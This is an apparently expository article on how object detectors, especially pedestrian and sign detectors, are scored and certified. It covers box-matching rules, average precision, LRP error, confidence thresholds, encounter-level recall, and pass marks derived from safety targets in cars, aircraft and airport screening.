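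The choice matters because the greatest number of pairs and the greatest total IoU can conflict. Suppose three people, each 10 wide, stand at 0, 2.5 and 5. The detector draws perfect boxes on the people at 0 and 2.5, misses the person at 5, and puts a stray box at −2.5. Boxes at neighbouring positions have an IoU of 7.5 / 12.5 = 0.6. Maximising the number of pairs matches the stray box to the first person, the first person's box to the second, and the second person's box to the third. Precision and recall are then both perfect, even though the detector missed a person.

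Matching for the greatest total IoU selects the two perfect pairs, which total 2.0, over the three shifted pairs, which total 1.8. It correctly gives one miss and one false alarm. PASCAL's rule gives the same result for any confidence order of the boxes. COCO's rule does too, unless the stray box is the most confident and the first person's box is the second most confident.

Stillwagon, VandeLoo and Forest (2026), in *Maximum Matching Accuracy*, compared optimal and greedy matching on microscope images of cells. They progressively enlarged, merged or shifted the ground-truth outlines and scored the results with both methods. Optimal matching scored higher, and the gap widened as the outlines became more distorted. They took the higher score as a sign of better matching, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a method that maximises total overlap can't score lower than greedy matching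 on a measure of total overlap. Their greedy method also went through the objects in sequence, so the size of the gap does not carry over to COCO's rule, which goes through the detections in order of confidence.

Stillwagon and colleagues acknowledge that optimal matching is slower than greedy matching. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of objects rather than the square, so doubling the objects in an image makes it take eight times as long instead of four. The way their own measure adds up pixels has two further drawbacks. It gives large objects more weight, and it can ignore redundant detections of an object that is already matched.

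An authority could score the same output under two matching rules instead of choosing one. PASCAL's rule gives a lower bound, since neither COCO's rule nor matching for total IoU can find fewer objects. Matching for the greatest number of pairs gives an upper bound. If the detector passes under PASCAL's rule, the choice of rule did not decide the result. If it passes only at the upper bound, someone should look at the crowded images.

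### One partner or several

All of these rules give each detection and each object at most one partner. Duplicate detections therefore count against the detector. This is deliberate, because Everingham and colleagues held developers responsible for filtering them out. But a single box around two people walking arm in arm also counts as one hit and one miss, even though a car that stops for the box has stopped for both people. Hoss points out that a test may instead allow one-to-many, many-to-one or many-to-many matches.

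*Redefining Instance Matching* (2026) gives scoring rules for regions when several predictions may match one object. The object counts as one true positive however many predictions match it, and the IoU is calculated from all of them combined. If a detector splits a lorry into cab and trailer, and each piece overlaps the lorry enough to qualify, the lorry counts as found once, with the IoU of the two pieces together. Allowing one box to match several objects would be risky in a pedestrian test, because an oversized box could then count as detecting a whole group.

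### Differences between tools

Two programs that offer "COCO-style" scoring can give different results. According to Voxel51, an object marked as a crowd can have several true positives in FiftyOne, whereas COCO's program leaves those detections out. With 8 true positives, 4 false positives and 10 boxes inside a crowd region, COCO's precision is 8/12 = 0.67, but it would be 18/22 = 0.82 if the 10 boxes counted as true positives.

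Detectron2 includes a faster version of COCO's scoring but calls it unofficial, and recommends the original for published results. Its PASCAL code comes with a warning that results will be close but not identical to the official ones. That code also rounds confidence scores to three decimal places, which creates ties among detections with nearly equal scores.

Some tools match more than once for different purposes. The *Evaluation* guide for hotcoco, another COCO scoring program, describes a separate matching pass across classes that shows which ones a detector confuses. Another function sorts errors into types, which can make a score easier to interpret. In the ten-pedestrian example, the second box on one pedestrian would be a duplicate, the box on the legs would be a localisation error (if its IoU is at least 0.1), and the boxes on the lamp post and the dummy would be background errors.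 The tenth pedestrian would be the only miss, because the function counts the box on the legs as a localisation error without also counting that pedestrian as missed.

### What a test has to state

Hoss compiled a checklist of the choices that decide what counts as a hit, a false alarm or a miss in tests of automated vehicles. It leaves the choices open, but testers have to report them:

- the area that the tested system can see, the area that the ground truth covers, and how the test treats objects hidden from either;
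- how people or software produced the ground truth, and how accurate it is;
- which places and objects the test leaves out;
- the error from converting positions between sensors, if the ground truth comes from a different viewpoint such as a drone;
- the measure of distance or overlap, its threshold, and anything that forbids a pair, such as a different class;
- the matching algorithm and the number of partners it allows;
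- what happens when rules conflict, for example when a pedestrian stands just inside the tested area and the detection lies just outside it;
- how pairs carry over from one moment to the next, and whether one missed frame counts as a miss;
- how the test treats confidence scores and other uncertainties.

Many tests ignore computing time because they compare a detection with the ground truth from the moment the sensor recorded the data. If the system takes 0.2 seconds to output a box, a car approaching at 14 metres per second has moved 2.8 metres by then. Under a 2-metre limit on centre distance, the detection is a hit if the test ignores this delay, but a false alarm and a miss if the test includes it.

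Hoss applied the checklist to the tracking task of the nuScenes benchmark and to an earlier test by Hoss's own group, which used a drone to check a lidar sensor at an intersection:

| Choice | nuScenes tracking | Hoss's drone test |
|---|---|---|
| Objects tested | Several classes, up to 40–50 m away | Cars on the road only |
| Largest centre distance | 2 m | 1.5 m, averaged over a whole track |
| Partners allowed | One each | Several tracks per car |
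| Over time | Keeps a pair while it is within the limit, even if a closer candidate appears | Matches entire tracks |
| Confidence | Averages over 40 thresholds | Uses no threshold |
| Missed frames | Count as misses | Test did not compute misses |

The original publication of the drone test omitted five details that the checklist calls for, including that several tracks could match the same car and that the test used no confidence threshold. Hoss concedes that even the completed table does not fully define either test.

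## Confidence thresholds, precision–recall curves and average precision

The counts of hits, false alarms and misses depend on both the matching rule and the confidence threshold, so the same detector can pass a test at one threshold and fail it at another.

### From a threshold to a curve

Suppose the detector in the ten-pedestrian example gave its eight correct boxes scores of 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.55 and 0.33. It also gave its four false alarms scores of 0.90 (the shop-window dummy), 0.62 (the box on the legs), 0.41 (the second box on one pedestrian) and 0.20 (the lamp post).

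| Confidence threshold | Boxes kept | Correct boxes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 11 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

With pass marks of 0.60 for precision and 0.75 for recall, the detector passes at the two lowest thresholds and fails at the other four. Lowering the threshold can only add boxes, so recall never falls. Precision usually falls, but it can also rise, as it does when the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.70, which adds three correct boxes and no false ones.

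The precision–recall curve plots precision against recall for every possible threshold. The operating point is the point on this curve for the threshold used in service.

### Average precision, step by step

Average precision (AP) condenses the whole curve into one number. For one class and one IoU threshold, COCO's program computes it like this:

1. It sorts the detections from all images by confidence and goes down the list, keeping running totals of true and false positives.
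2. After each detection, it works out precision and recall from the totals so far.
3. It then goes back up the list. Wherever precision is lower than at the next detection down, it raises it to that value, so that precision never increases as recall grows.
4. For each of 101 recall levels (0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1), it takes the precision at the first detection where recall reaches that level. If recall never gets there, the value is 0.
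5. It averages the 101 values.

In the simplest case, the eight correct boxes have the eight highest scores. Precision is then 1 at the 81 recall levels from 0 to 0.80 and 0 at the remaining 20, so the AP is 81 / 101 = 0.802.

With the scores in the table, false alarms rank between the correct detections. The interpolated precision is 1 at 31 of the 101 recall levels, 0.857 at 30, 0.778 at 10, 0.727 at 10 and 0 at the remaining 20, so the AP drops to 0.711.

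The motive for step 3 is reasonable, since nobody would choose a threshold of 0.90 if 0.70 gives both higher precision and higher recall. But the step can inflate the score of a class with few examples. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, compared AP with and without it for six detectors. For people, with 21,554 examples in COCO's validation images, the step raised AP by less than 0.1 points on average. For toasters, with 17 examples, it raised AP by 2.2 points on average and by 6.2 for one detector.

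AP also depends on how a program measures the area under the curve. When Oksuz and colleagues scored three detectors on PASCAL's images, COCO's code gave each an AP almost 3 points higher than PASCAL's code did (80.0 against 77.3 for one). They attribute the gap to COCO's use of 101 recall levels, whereas PASCAL's code calculates the area exactly. A pass mark for AP would therefore have to name the program as well.

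COCO repeats the calculation for each of its 80 classes at ten IoU thresholds and averages the 800 results, leaving out any class with no objects in the test set. This mean average precision (mAP) can be high even when the AP for pedestrians is low, if the other 79 classes score well. If the eight correct boxes in the simplest case all had an IoU of 0.77, the AP for pedestrians would be 0.802 at six of the thresholds and 0 at the other four, an average of 0.48.

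### Why AP can rank detectors but not certify one

Researchers who publish a detector don't know which threshold other people will choose, so a score that covers all thresholds, such as mAP, makes sense. mAP also ranks detectors sensibly. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, scored eight common detectors with a measure based on each one's best thresholds. The ranking matched mAP's, except that the new measure separated two detectors with equal mAP.

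A vehicle runs at one threshold per class, however, and AP does not depend on that threshold. In the simplest case above, AP is 0.802 whether 4 or 4,000 false alarms rank below the eight correct boxes. At a threshold low enough to keep all 4,008 boxes, precision would be 0.002.

AP also depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would then discard every box. Real detectors differ in the scale of their scores. Oksuz and colleagues (2020) found that ATSS and a version of Faster R-CNN had the same mAP, 39.4%, but for both classes they plotted, people and broccoli, ATSS had no correct detections at thresholds above 0.75.

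In their 2018 work, Oksuz and colleagues drew three imaginary detectors with very different curves and an AP of 0.5 each, all looking at the same image of four objects:

- The sparse detector finds two of the four objects and makes no false alarms.
- The duplicating detector finds all four, but adds a false box next to each correct one. (Its AP is 0.5 if each false box ranks just above the correct one.)
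- The mixed detector has high precision at low recall and low precision at high recall.

An authority that saw only the AP could not tell a car with the sparse detector from one with the duplicating detector. The first car would miss half of the people in front of it at any threshold. The second would miss nobody, and its extra boxes would lie close to real people.

Setting a confidence threshold can lower AP because it cuts off the high-recall end of the curve. Oksuz and colleagues tested this on video by linking boxes from one frame to the next and discarding those with confidence below 0.5. AP fell from 0.619 for the plain detector to 0.544, although at the best operating points precision improved and recall stayed the same. Developers who want a high AP therefore have a reason to keep very doubtful boxes, including hedged predictions.

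Meta's *SAM 3* (2025), which presents a model that finds objects from a text prompt, scores only predictions with a confidence above 0.5, to imitate real use. On LVIS, this score reversed the ranking of two detectors by AP. A version of OWLv2 had a higher AP than LLMDet-L, 45.5 against 42.0, but scored lower on the new measure, 30.2 against 39.3. The threshold may not explain the whole reversal, since the new score also measures whether a model recognises that an object is absent.

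### The localisation-recall-precision error

Oksuz and colleagues proposed the localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error as an alternative to AP. At a given confidence threshold, with a minimum IoU of τ,

LRP = (sum over true positives of (1 − IoU) / (1 − τ) + FP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN)

Each false alarm and each miss adds 1 to the numerator. A correct box adds between 0, for a perfect fit, and 1, for an IoU that barely reaches τ. Dividing by the total number of false alarms, misses and correct boxes gives an average error from 0 (perfect) to 1 (nothing found).

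Suppose the correct boxes in the ten-pedestrian example all have an IoU of 0.8. With τ = 0.5, each adds 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 to the numerator of the error. At a confidence threshold of 0.30 there are 8 correct boxes, 3 false alarms and 2 misses, so the error is (3.2 + 3 + 2) / 13 = 0.63. The error is 0.65 at a threshold of 0.50 and 0.66 at a threshold of 0.10. The lowest error over all thresholds, here 0.63, is the optimal LRP error, and its threshold, 0.30, is a candidate for use in service.

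The best threshold can vary greatly between classes. For one version of Faster R-CNN, it ranged from 0.39 to 0.94 across COCO's classes, so any single threshold would have been far from the best for some of them.

LRP has the advantage of describing a detector at an actual threshold, but its total cannot certify one either. The sparse detector and the duplicating detector have the same error, 2 / 4 = 0.5 and 4 / 8 = 0.5 respectively. The difference shows only in the separate parts: the average looseness of the correct boxes, 1 − precision and 1 − recall.

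The standard formula treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. Oksuz and colleagues allow weights in both the numerator and the denominator. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the sparse detector's error rises to 20 / 22 = 0.91 and the duplicating detector's stays at 0.5. This ranking is better for a car, but whoever chooses the weight of ten has to justify it.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

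The optimal LRP error has another drawback as a test score: finding the best threshold requires the test answers. In the ten-pedestrian example, 0.30 works well because the lamp post happened to score 0.20 and the eighth pedestrian 0.33. On the next street, a lamp post may score 0.35 and a pedestrian 0.25. A developer who chooses the threshold after seeing the results fits it to these chance differences, so a pass is too little evidence of how the detector will perform on new images.

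The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on a separate set of labelled images, called validation data, and keep it for the test. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) did this for detectors that search drone images for missing people. It chose one threshold per detector and dataset on clear images and used it for all 28 test conditions, which included smoke, rain and darkness, because a rescue team has to set the threshold before a mission. Choosing a new one for each condition would measure a best case that the team never gets.

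A frozen threshold can also exaggerate a failure if the detector still finds people but gives them lower scores. AP is a good way to check for this in a safety test. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did so by reporting AP at an IoU of 0.5 next to their main results. Recall was zero in the darkest condition, and AP confirmed that the threshold was not the cause.

The best threshold depends on how misses and false alarms are weighted, as well as on the validation data. Vinaykumar and Kamasani maximised F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R) and weights misses and false alarms equally. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting dangerous currents at beaches, instead maximises F2 on its validation images. F2 gives a miss the weight of four false alarms.

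Even F2 may give misses too little weight for pedestrians. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) compared detectors at a fixed threshold of 0.05. YOLOv10n had the highest F1, with 745 false alarms and 66 misses, while YOLO11n had 920 false alarms and 46 misses. YOLOv10n also had the higher F2, 0.88 to 0.87. YOLO11n scores higher only if a miss counts as much as about eight false alarms, which would be excessive for apples but not for people in front of a car.

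An authority could instead require a threshold with a statistical guarantee. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) sets such a threshold for models that draw a box around a described object. It fixes 41 candidate thresholds in advance and tests them in a set order on separate labelled examples. With a stated probability, the error rate among the boxes that the chosen threshold keeps is then below a target.

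With 400 labelled examples, a target error rate of 10% and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the method found a threshold in 98% of 1,000 random trials. The true error rate exceeded the target in 2.1% of them. This guarantee limits false boxes, so an authority would need a similar guarantee for missed objects.

Any such guarantee covers only images like the ones used to choose the threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies that set thresholds on ordinary validation images and then applied them in other conditions, and notes that neither threshold can guarantee a miss rate in those conditions. In one study, a detector was trained on one set of driving images and tested on another, and most of its errors at the chosen threshold were missed objects.

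### Precision depends on how common the objects are

A fixed threshold still leaves precision at the mercy of the test images. If a detector has recall r and draws f false boxes per image, and there are n objects per image on average, then

precision = r × n / (r × n + f)

With a recall of 0.9 and 0.1 false boxes per image, the same detector can have very different precision:

| Objects per image | Correct boxes per image | False boxes per image | Precision |
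|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 1.4 | 1.26 | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 (one every 20 images) | 0.045 | 0.1 | 0.31 |

The middle row matches the Caltech pedestrian benchmark, which has about 350,000 boxes in 250,000 labelled frames. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues recorded the video for *Pedestrian Detection* from a car in parts of Los Angeles chosen for their many pedestrians, and even there about half of the frames contained no pedestrians. Pedestrians would be much rarer on a country road.

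This detector would meet a precision mark of 0.90 on the first two sets of images and miss it on the last. To reach 0.90 with one pedestrian every 20 images, it would have to cut its false boxes from one every 10 images to one every 200. A precision mark is therefore meaningful only when stated with the number of objects per image in the test and in service.

### False alarms per image and per hour

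Pedestrian detection researchers often avoid this problem by plotting the miss rate (1 − recall) against false positives per image. Adding people to a test set does not automatically improve either number.

Their usual summary, the log-average miss rate, has the same main fault as AP, in that it does not describe any single operating point. It averages the miss rates at nine levels between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image on a logarithmic scale. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) instead focuses on the miss rate at 0.1 false positives per image, which it treats as a reasonable working condition for a real system.

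At 30 images per second, 0.1 false boxes per image comes to 10,800 an hour. Many of them would belong to the same mistake, since one shop-window dummy may stay in view for several seconds. If each mistake lasted three seconds, there would be 120 an hour, which is still far too many for a car that brakes for each one. The number of separate mistakes per hour of driving is closer to what passengers would notice, and it doesn't double when the camera's frame rate does.

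These rates are steadier than precision but not constant, because a shopping street has more mannequins and posters than a motorway. Some false boxes also appear only where there are people. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) separates these from "ghost detections", which are unrelated to any pedestrian. A box counts as a ghost if its centre is not close to any pedestrian's and its IoU with every pedestrian is below 0.25.

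In the ten-pedestrian example, the boxes on the dummy and the lamp post are ghosts, but the duplicate is not. Feifel and colleagues argue that ghosts disrupt an automated vehicle most, and they count ghosts per image. This count should also change less between a crowded test set and an empty road than the total number of false positives does.

### Frames and encounters

Recall has a similar problem in video. The 350,000 boxes in the Caltech benchmark show only about 2,300 different people, each visible for an average of 5 seconds, or about 150 frames.

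A detector that finds 90% of the boxes may miss everyone in a random tenth of the frames, so a car would lose sight of each person for only a fraction of a second at a time. Or it may find 2,070 of 2,300 people in every frame they appear in and never find the other 230. If everyone is visible for equally long, recall per frame is 0.90 in both cases. Recall per encounter, which counts each person once, is 1.00 in the first case and 0.90 in the second.

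Counting frames also gives the most weight to people who stay in view longest. At 30 frames per second, someone who waits at a crossing for ten seconds contributes 300 frames, while someone who steps out from behind a van half a second before the car arrives contributes 15.

A large number of frames can also make a result look more certain than it is. For a recall of 0.90, the 95% margin of error is about 0.1 percentage points if all 350,000 boxes are independent, but about 1.2 points if only the 2,300 people are independent. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a mobile robot, therefore plans to report recall per encounter alongside the usual scores.

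An encounter count needs its own definition of a hit, because one detection in 150 frames should not be enough. The detector should also find the person early enough to warn the driver. Dollár and colleagues calculated that, for a car travelling at 55 km/h, a pedestrian 30 pixels tall in their images is 4 seconds away and one 80 pixels tall is only 1.5 seconds away, which may be too late for a warning. A test could count an encounter as a hit only if the detector finds the person in, say, ten consecutive frames before the person is 1.5 seconds away.

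## Where pass marks come from

Once evaluators have settled the overlap rule, the matching rule and the confidence threshold, they still have to decide how high precision and recall must be. Some pass marks are conventional round numbers, while others are calculated from how often the system is allowed to fail.

### The case for pass marks

A fixed test set with fixed marks lets an authority compare manufacturers, which is hard to do from their own figures. For its *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), CASRA, a Swiss research centre for aviation security, surveyed companies that sell software for spotting weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Those that disclosed their detection rates reported rates above 80% for almost all kinds of item, and often above 90%. Reported false-alarm rates ranged from almost 0 to 10%. CASRA warned that the detection rates were only a rough guide, because the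 companies had tested on different items. A company that tests on handguns lying flat has an easier task than one that tests on knives seen edge-on.

A pass mark also works for any detector design. Evaluators can count a neural network's misses even though they cannot trace its code to requirements. The test is repeatable because a trained network normally gives the same output for the same image. Anyone with the output and the ground truth can check the score without knowing how the detector works.

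These are good reasons to set a mark, but they don't help anyone choose its level. An authority that asked vehicles for a cryptographic proof of a pass, as *Hermes' Seal* proposes, would still have to choose the level.

### A mark set by convention

A Swiss project shows how a conventional mark works. *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*, by Billeter, Brunner and colleagues, describes a scheme that Zurich University of Applied Sciences is developing with CertX, a certification company. Its first version has 44 objectives for reliability and 156 ways of showing that a system meets them. Under one objective, the applicant chooses performance metrics, justifies the choice, and states the performance expected on training, validation and test data.

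Billeter and colleagues tried the scheme on a hypothetical product that finds construction vehicles. They trained YOLOv5, a widely used detector, on 85% of a set of 12,963 images, and kept 10% for validation and 5% for testing. Their goal was a precision above 90%, averaged over seven classes. They say openly that this figure was arbitrary, since they wanted to demonstrate the assessment and not to build the best detector. Training continued until the detector exceeded 90% on the validation images. The test images gave these results:

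| Class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dump truck | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Loader | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Excavator | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Roller | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Mobile crane | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Bulldozer | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Grader | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Precision averages 0.87 over the seven classes, so the detector fell short of its goal on the test images. Recall had no pass mark, so a version with slightly better precision would have passed even if it still missed 41% of the mobile cranes. That 41% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points, because only about 23 of the dataset's 456 cranes are in the test images.

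The scheme also calls for tests in simulated fog, snow, dust and camera noise. Billeter and colleagues found that these disturbances significantly affected the detector, especially in combination, and proposed using the results to set target ranges. Targets based on a detector's own results risk describing what it can already do.

Their results table also shows the value of outside checks. For six of the seven classes, the average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 is lower than its average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. That can't be right, because stricter thresholds make matching harder. Swapping the two rows would correct those six classes but make the seventh impossible.

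### Starting from a tolerable rate of harm

A mark derived from harm starts with the danger, for example:

accidents per hour = dangerous encounters per hour × chance of missing one × chance that nothing else prevents the accident

Suppose a pedestrian steps into a car's path once every 100 hours, and when the system misses the pedestrian, the driver and other safeguards fail to prevent a collision one time in ten. If society tolerates one such accident in ten million hours, the system may miss at most 1 encounter in 10,000. Each of these figures is open to dispute, but people can investigate them, which they can't do with a pass mark of "recall of at least 0.90" given without a derivation.

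To turn a limit per encounter into a recall mark, evaluators also need to know how many chances the detector gets and how the system combines the results. Pai (2025), of the NASA Ames contractor KBR, works this out for an aircraft in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*.

The example is a braking aid with a forward-facing camera. As the aircraft taxis, a neural network looks for no-entry signs, and the system warns the pilots if the aircraft is approaching a restricted area. Pai leaves out automatic braking and considers only the warning.

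Aviation rules allow fewer failures when the consequences are worse. Pilots also look out for signs themselves, so an earlier safety assessment classed a failed warning as minor, which permits one failure in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers then divided that allowance among the parts of the system that could cause a failure, and the sign detector's share was 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Since an average flight passes two such signs, the limit for each taxi operation is half that, or 2 failures in 10,000.

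The system has 12 frames in which to find the sign. Pai takes this number from the earlier assessment, but it can be reconstructed from the aircraft's speed and stopping distance. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. It covers 46 metres while the pilot takes 3 seconds to react and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, which is enough for 12 frames at ten per second.

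Under the confirmation rule, the system confirms a sign if it detects the sign in at least 6 of the 12 frames, in any order. It fails to confirm the sign if it misses it in 7 or more.

**The miss rate per frame.** If m is the chance of missing the sign in one frame, and each frame is an independent trial, the binomial formula gives the chance of failure:

P(failure) = sum over k from 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × m^k × (1 − m)^(12 − k)

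C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 frames are misses, so C(12, 7) is 792. With m = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^5 = 0.0000468, and the other five terms raise the total to 0.00005. That is 0.5 failures in 10,000, a quarter of the limit. The chance of failure reaches 2 in 10,000 when m is about 0.124. Pai chooses 0.1 to leave a margin.

A miss rate of at most 0.1 per frame sets the pass mark at a recall of 0.9 on test images that contain a sign.

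**The size of the test.** The measured miss rate can differ from the true one by chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely a large difference is. With n independent samples, the chance that the two differ by more than ε is at most 2 × e^(−2nε²). Pai sets this chance to 1 in 1,000 and ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) = 26,393

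A detector that misses 10% of that many samples almost certainly has a true miss rate below 11.2%, well under 12.4%. Pai notes that Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, would need about 6,800 samples.

### How far the derivation can be trusted

The recall mark depends heavily on the confirmation rule. Applying the binomial formula to other rules gives quite different marks for the same limit of 2 failures in 10,000:

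| Detections needed in 12 frames | Highest miss rate per frame | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Pai considers rules that need five to seven detections. The earlier assessment of the same aid required five and, using a less exact formula, allowed a miss rate of 0.19. By the binomial formula, that combination fails about 4 times in 10,000, twice Pai's limit. A system that needs only one detection can use a much weaker detector, but a single false box would then trigger a warning. A recall mark makes sense only together with the rule the system applies to its detections.

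The weakest assumption is that frames are independent, since successive frames look nearly alike. Under the formula, a limit 2,000 times as strict, 1 failure in ten million, would raise the required recall only from 0.88 to 0.96. Pai accepts that frames are not independent, but replies that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic sequences. That reply is fair only if they verify the limit of 2 failures in 10,000 as well as the recall of 0.9.

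Verifying the limit directly, without the binomial formula, may not be much harder. The 26,393 samples also have to be independent, so they should come from about that many different approaches to a sign. If the system confirmed the sign on 34,500 independent approaches without failure, evaluators could be 99.9% confident that it meets the limit. For 95% confidence, they would need 15,000.

Pai also requires that the share of misses in a set of 12 frames not exceed 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. This second requirement is harder to defend. Taken literally, it rules out three misses in 12 frames. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would break it on 11% of approaches, although the system would still confirm the sign on nearly all of them.

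The derivation also leaves out several things that a real test would need:

- Pai counts a detection as a hit if its label and box are correct, but does not say how much the box must overlap the sign. In the ten-pedestrian example, the same output had a recall of 0.80 or 0.90 depending on the overlap rule, so it would fail or reach Pai's mark accordingly.
- Pai assumes that nothing in view resembles a no-entry sign, and sets no mark for precision. Yet Pai's own analysis treats a false warning and a missing one as two forms of the same malfunction, and then spends the whole allowance on missing ones. Pai admits that the requirements are therefore more optimistic than they should be.
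- The camera works, is correctly calibrated and sends its images in the right order. Pai leaves the effect of degraded or unusual images to future work.

The limit is lenient because pilots are the main safeguard. A system that had to stop the aircraft on its own could face a far stricter limit.

Even with these gaps, the derivation goes further than most. Pai reviewed earlier safety arguments for pedestrian detectors and found that they contain examples of required scores but little explanation of how those scores follow from a safety goal.

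### Airport screening

Airports have long used pass marks for machines whose misses could kill people. The National Academies' *Bulk Explosives Detection* describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified scanners for checked baggage in the late 1990s. A scanner had to

- detect at least a set share of bags with explosives,
- raise false alarms on no more than a set share of harmless bags, and
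- process at least 450 bags an hour.

The first two figures are classified. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to judge their chances of success, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the pass marks are high enough. The third requirement keeps manufacturers from improving accuracy by taking more time than an airport has.

Evaluators scored this test by bag, so they needed no boxes or matching rule. An alarm on a bag that contained a bomb counted as a detection, even if a harmless object had set it off. Suppose a scanner recognises 80% of bombs and raises alarms for harmless objects in 30% of bags. Some of the bombs it fails to recognise will be in bags that set off an alarm anyway, so its measured detection rate is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.86. The National Academies panel recommended recording whether the alarm pointed to the explosive.

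The result also depends on what is in the bags. The test bags lacked many ordinary items, such as food and liquids, and the panel suggested that this could explain why false alarms at airports were about 50% above the certified maximum. The automatic detection rate in San Francisco was still 102% of the required minimum, compared with 106% in the laboratory, but it fell once human operators started to clear alarms.

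An earlier test protocol, also from the National Academies, sets safeguards for such a test. Manufacturers may calibrate their machine on the test bags beforehand, but may not change any settings once the test starts. Nobody tells them where the explosives will be or how often each type will appear. The test team disconnects modems and repeatedly scans a set of control bags to check that the machine's response stays the same.

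The protocol also gives the number of bags the test needs. To estimate a detection rate of 90% to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, evaluators need 387 bags with explosives. To distinguish a rate of 90% from one of 85%, they need 470. Under the second calculation, a machine passes unless the results show that it falls short of the mark, so with 470 bags, a machine that finds 88% of the explosives would still pass a 90% mark. An authority that wanted proof of safety would require the results to show that the machine meets the mark, which would take a result well above 90%.

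Software that recognises knives and guns by shape is newer. It typically marks a suspect item with a coloured box on the operator's screen, so it is an object detector. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) has let such software analyse images from explosive-detection scanners in place of a human screener since April 2023. Screeners still have to resolve every alarm, but nobody has to look at a bag that raises none, so a miss has no human backup. The regulation provides for three performance standards but leaves their details to a separate decision, and it contains no minimum detection rate or matching rule.

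The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, coordinates the laboratory tests. Its public list, updated in July 2026, has two entries for this kind of software, both at Standard 1 (ECAC, 2026). SeeTrue's product joined the list in January 2026 and Smiths Detection's in April. SeeTrue (2026) says it had already obtained Dutch national certification in April 2025, and Passenger Terminal Today reports that the Netherlands and Germany had approved the Smiths product before ECAC listed it.

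Each entry names the scanner, the version of the detection algorithm and the part numbers of the trays. ECAC states in its *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* that its evaluation holds only for the listed configuration and is not an approval, which is up to national authorities. This limit is sensible for any detector because a software update can change which objects it misses. ECAC's managers can accept a change that they judge not to affect detection, as they did for the Smiths product in May 2026.

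Britain's Home Office took a similar approach to video surveillance with i-LIDS, a library of recorded scenes such as intruders approaching a fence. It released part of the footage to developers and kept the rest for its own tests. Scoring is by event, and an alarm counts as correct if it comes soon enough after the event begins. The score combines precision and recall, weighted differently for systems that alert a guard than for systems that only start a recording.

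### What standards and laws require

The main standards and laws for cars, aircraft and AI in general don't set a minimum precision or recall for object detectors. Most don't mention how to match boxes either.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a car's driving function works as designed but its design or sensors are not good enough. Patel and Jung (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that the standard requires the remaining risk to meet acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle. Developers can derive performance targets for a sensor or detector from these criteria, but the standard uses the term "performance targets" without defining it. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, also requires developers to tell the people responsible for the larger system if an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some of its possible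 inputs.

Patel and Jung therefore had to choose their own rules for testing a lidar detector. They counted a box as correct if it had an IoU of at least 0.5 with a labelled car, and set a limit on the average share of wrong boxes per frame. A detector can meet that limit by rejecting almost every box, so they also reported the share of correct boxes that it keeps.

**Aircraft.** The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance on machine learning in 2024. According to Pai, it proposes linking a model's performance to the permitted failure rate, but does not explain how to derive the performance requirement, which metrics to use or what values are acceptable. Industry committees in Europe and the US are writing more detailed standards, and Pai's work has contributed to them.

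**The EU AI Act.** The European Commission's *Article 15* page says high-risk AI systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", and providers must declare that level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. The Act largely leaves cars and aircraft to their own approval laws.

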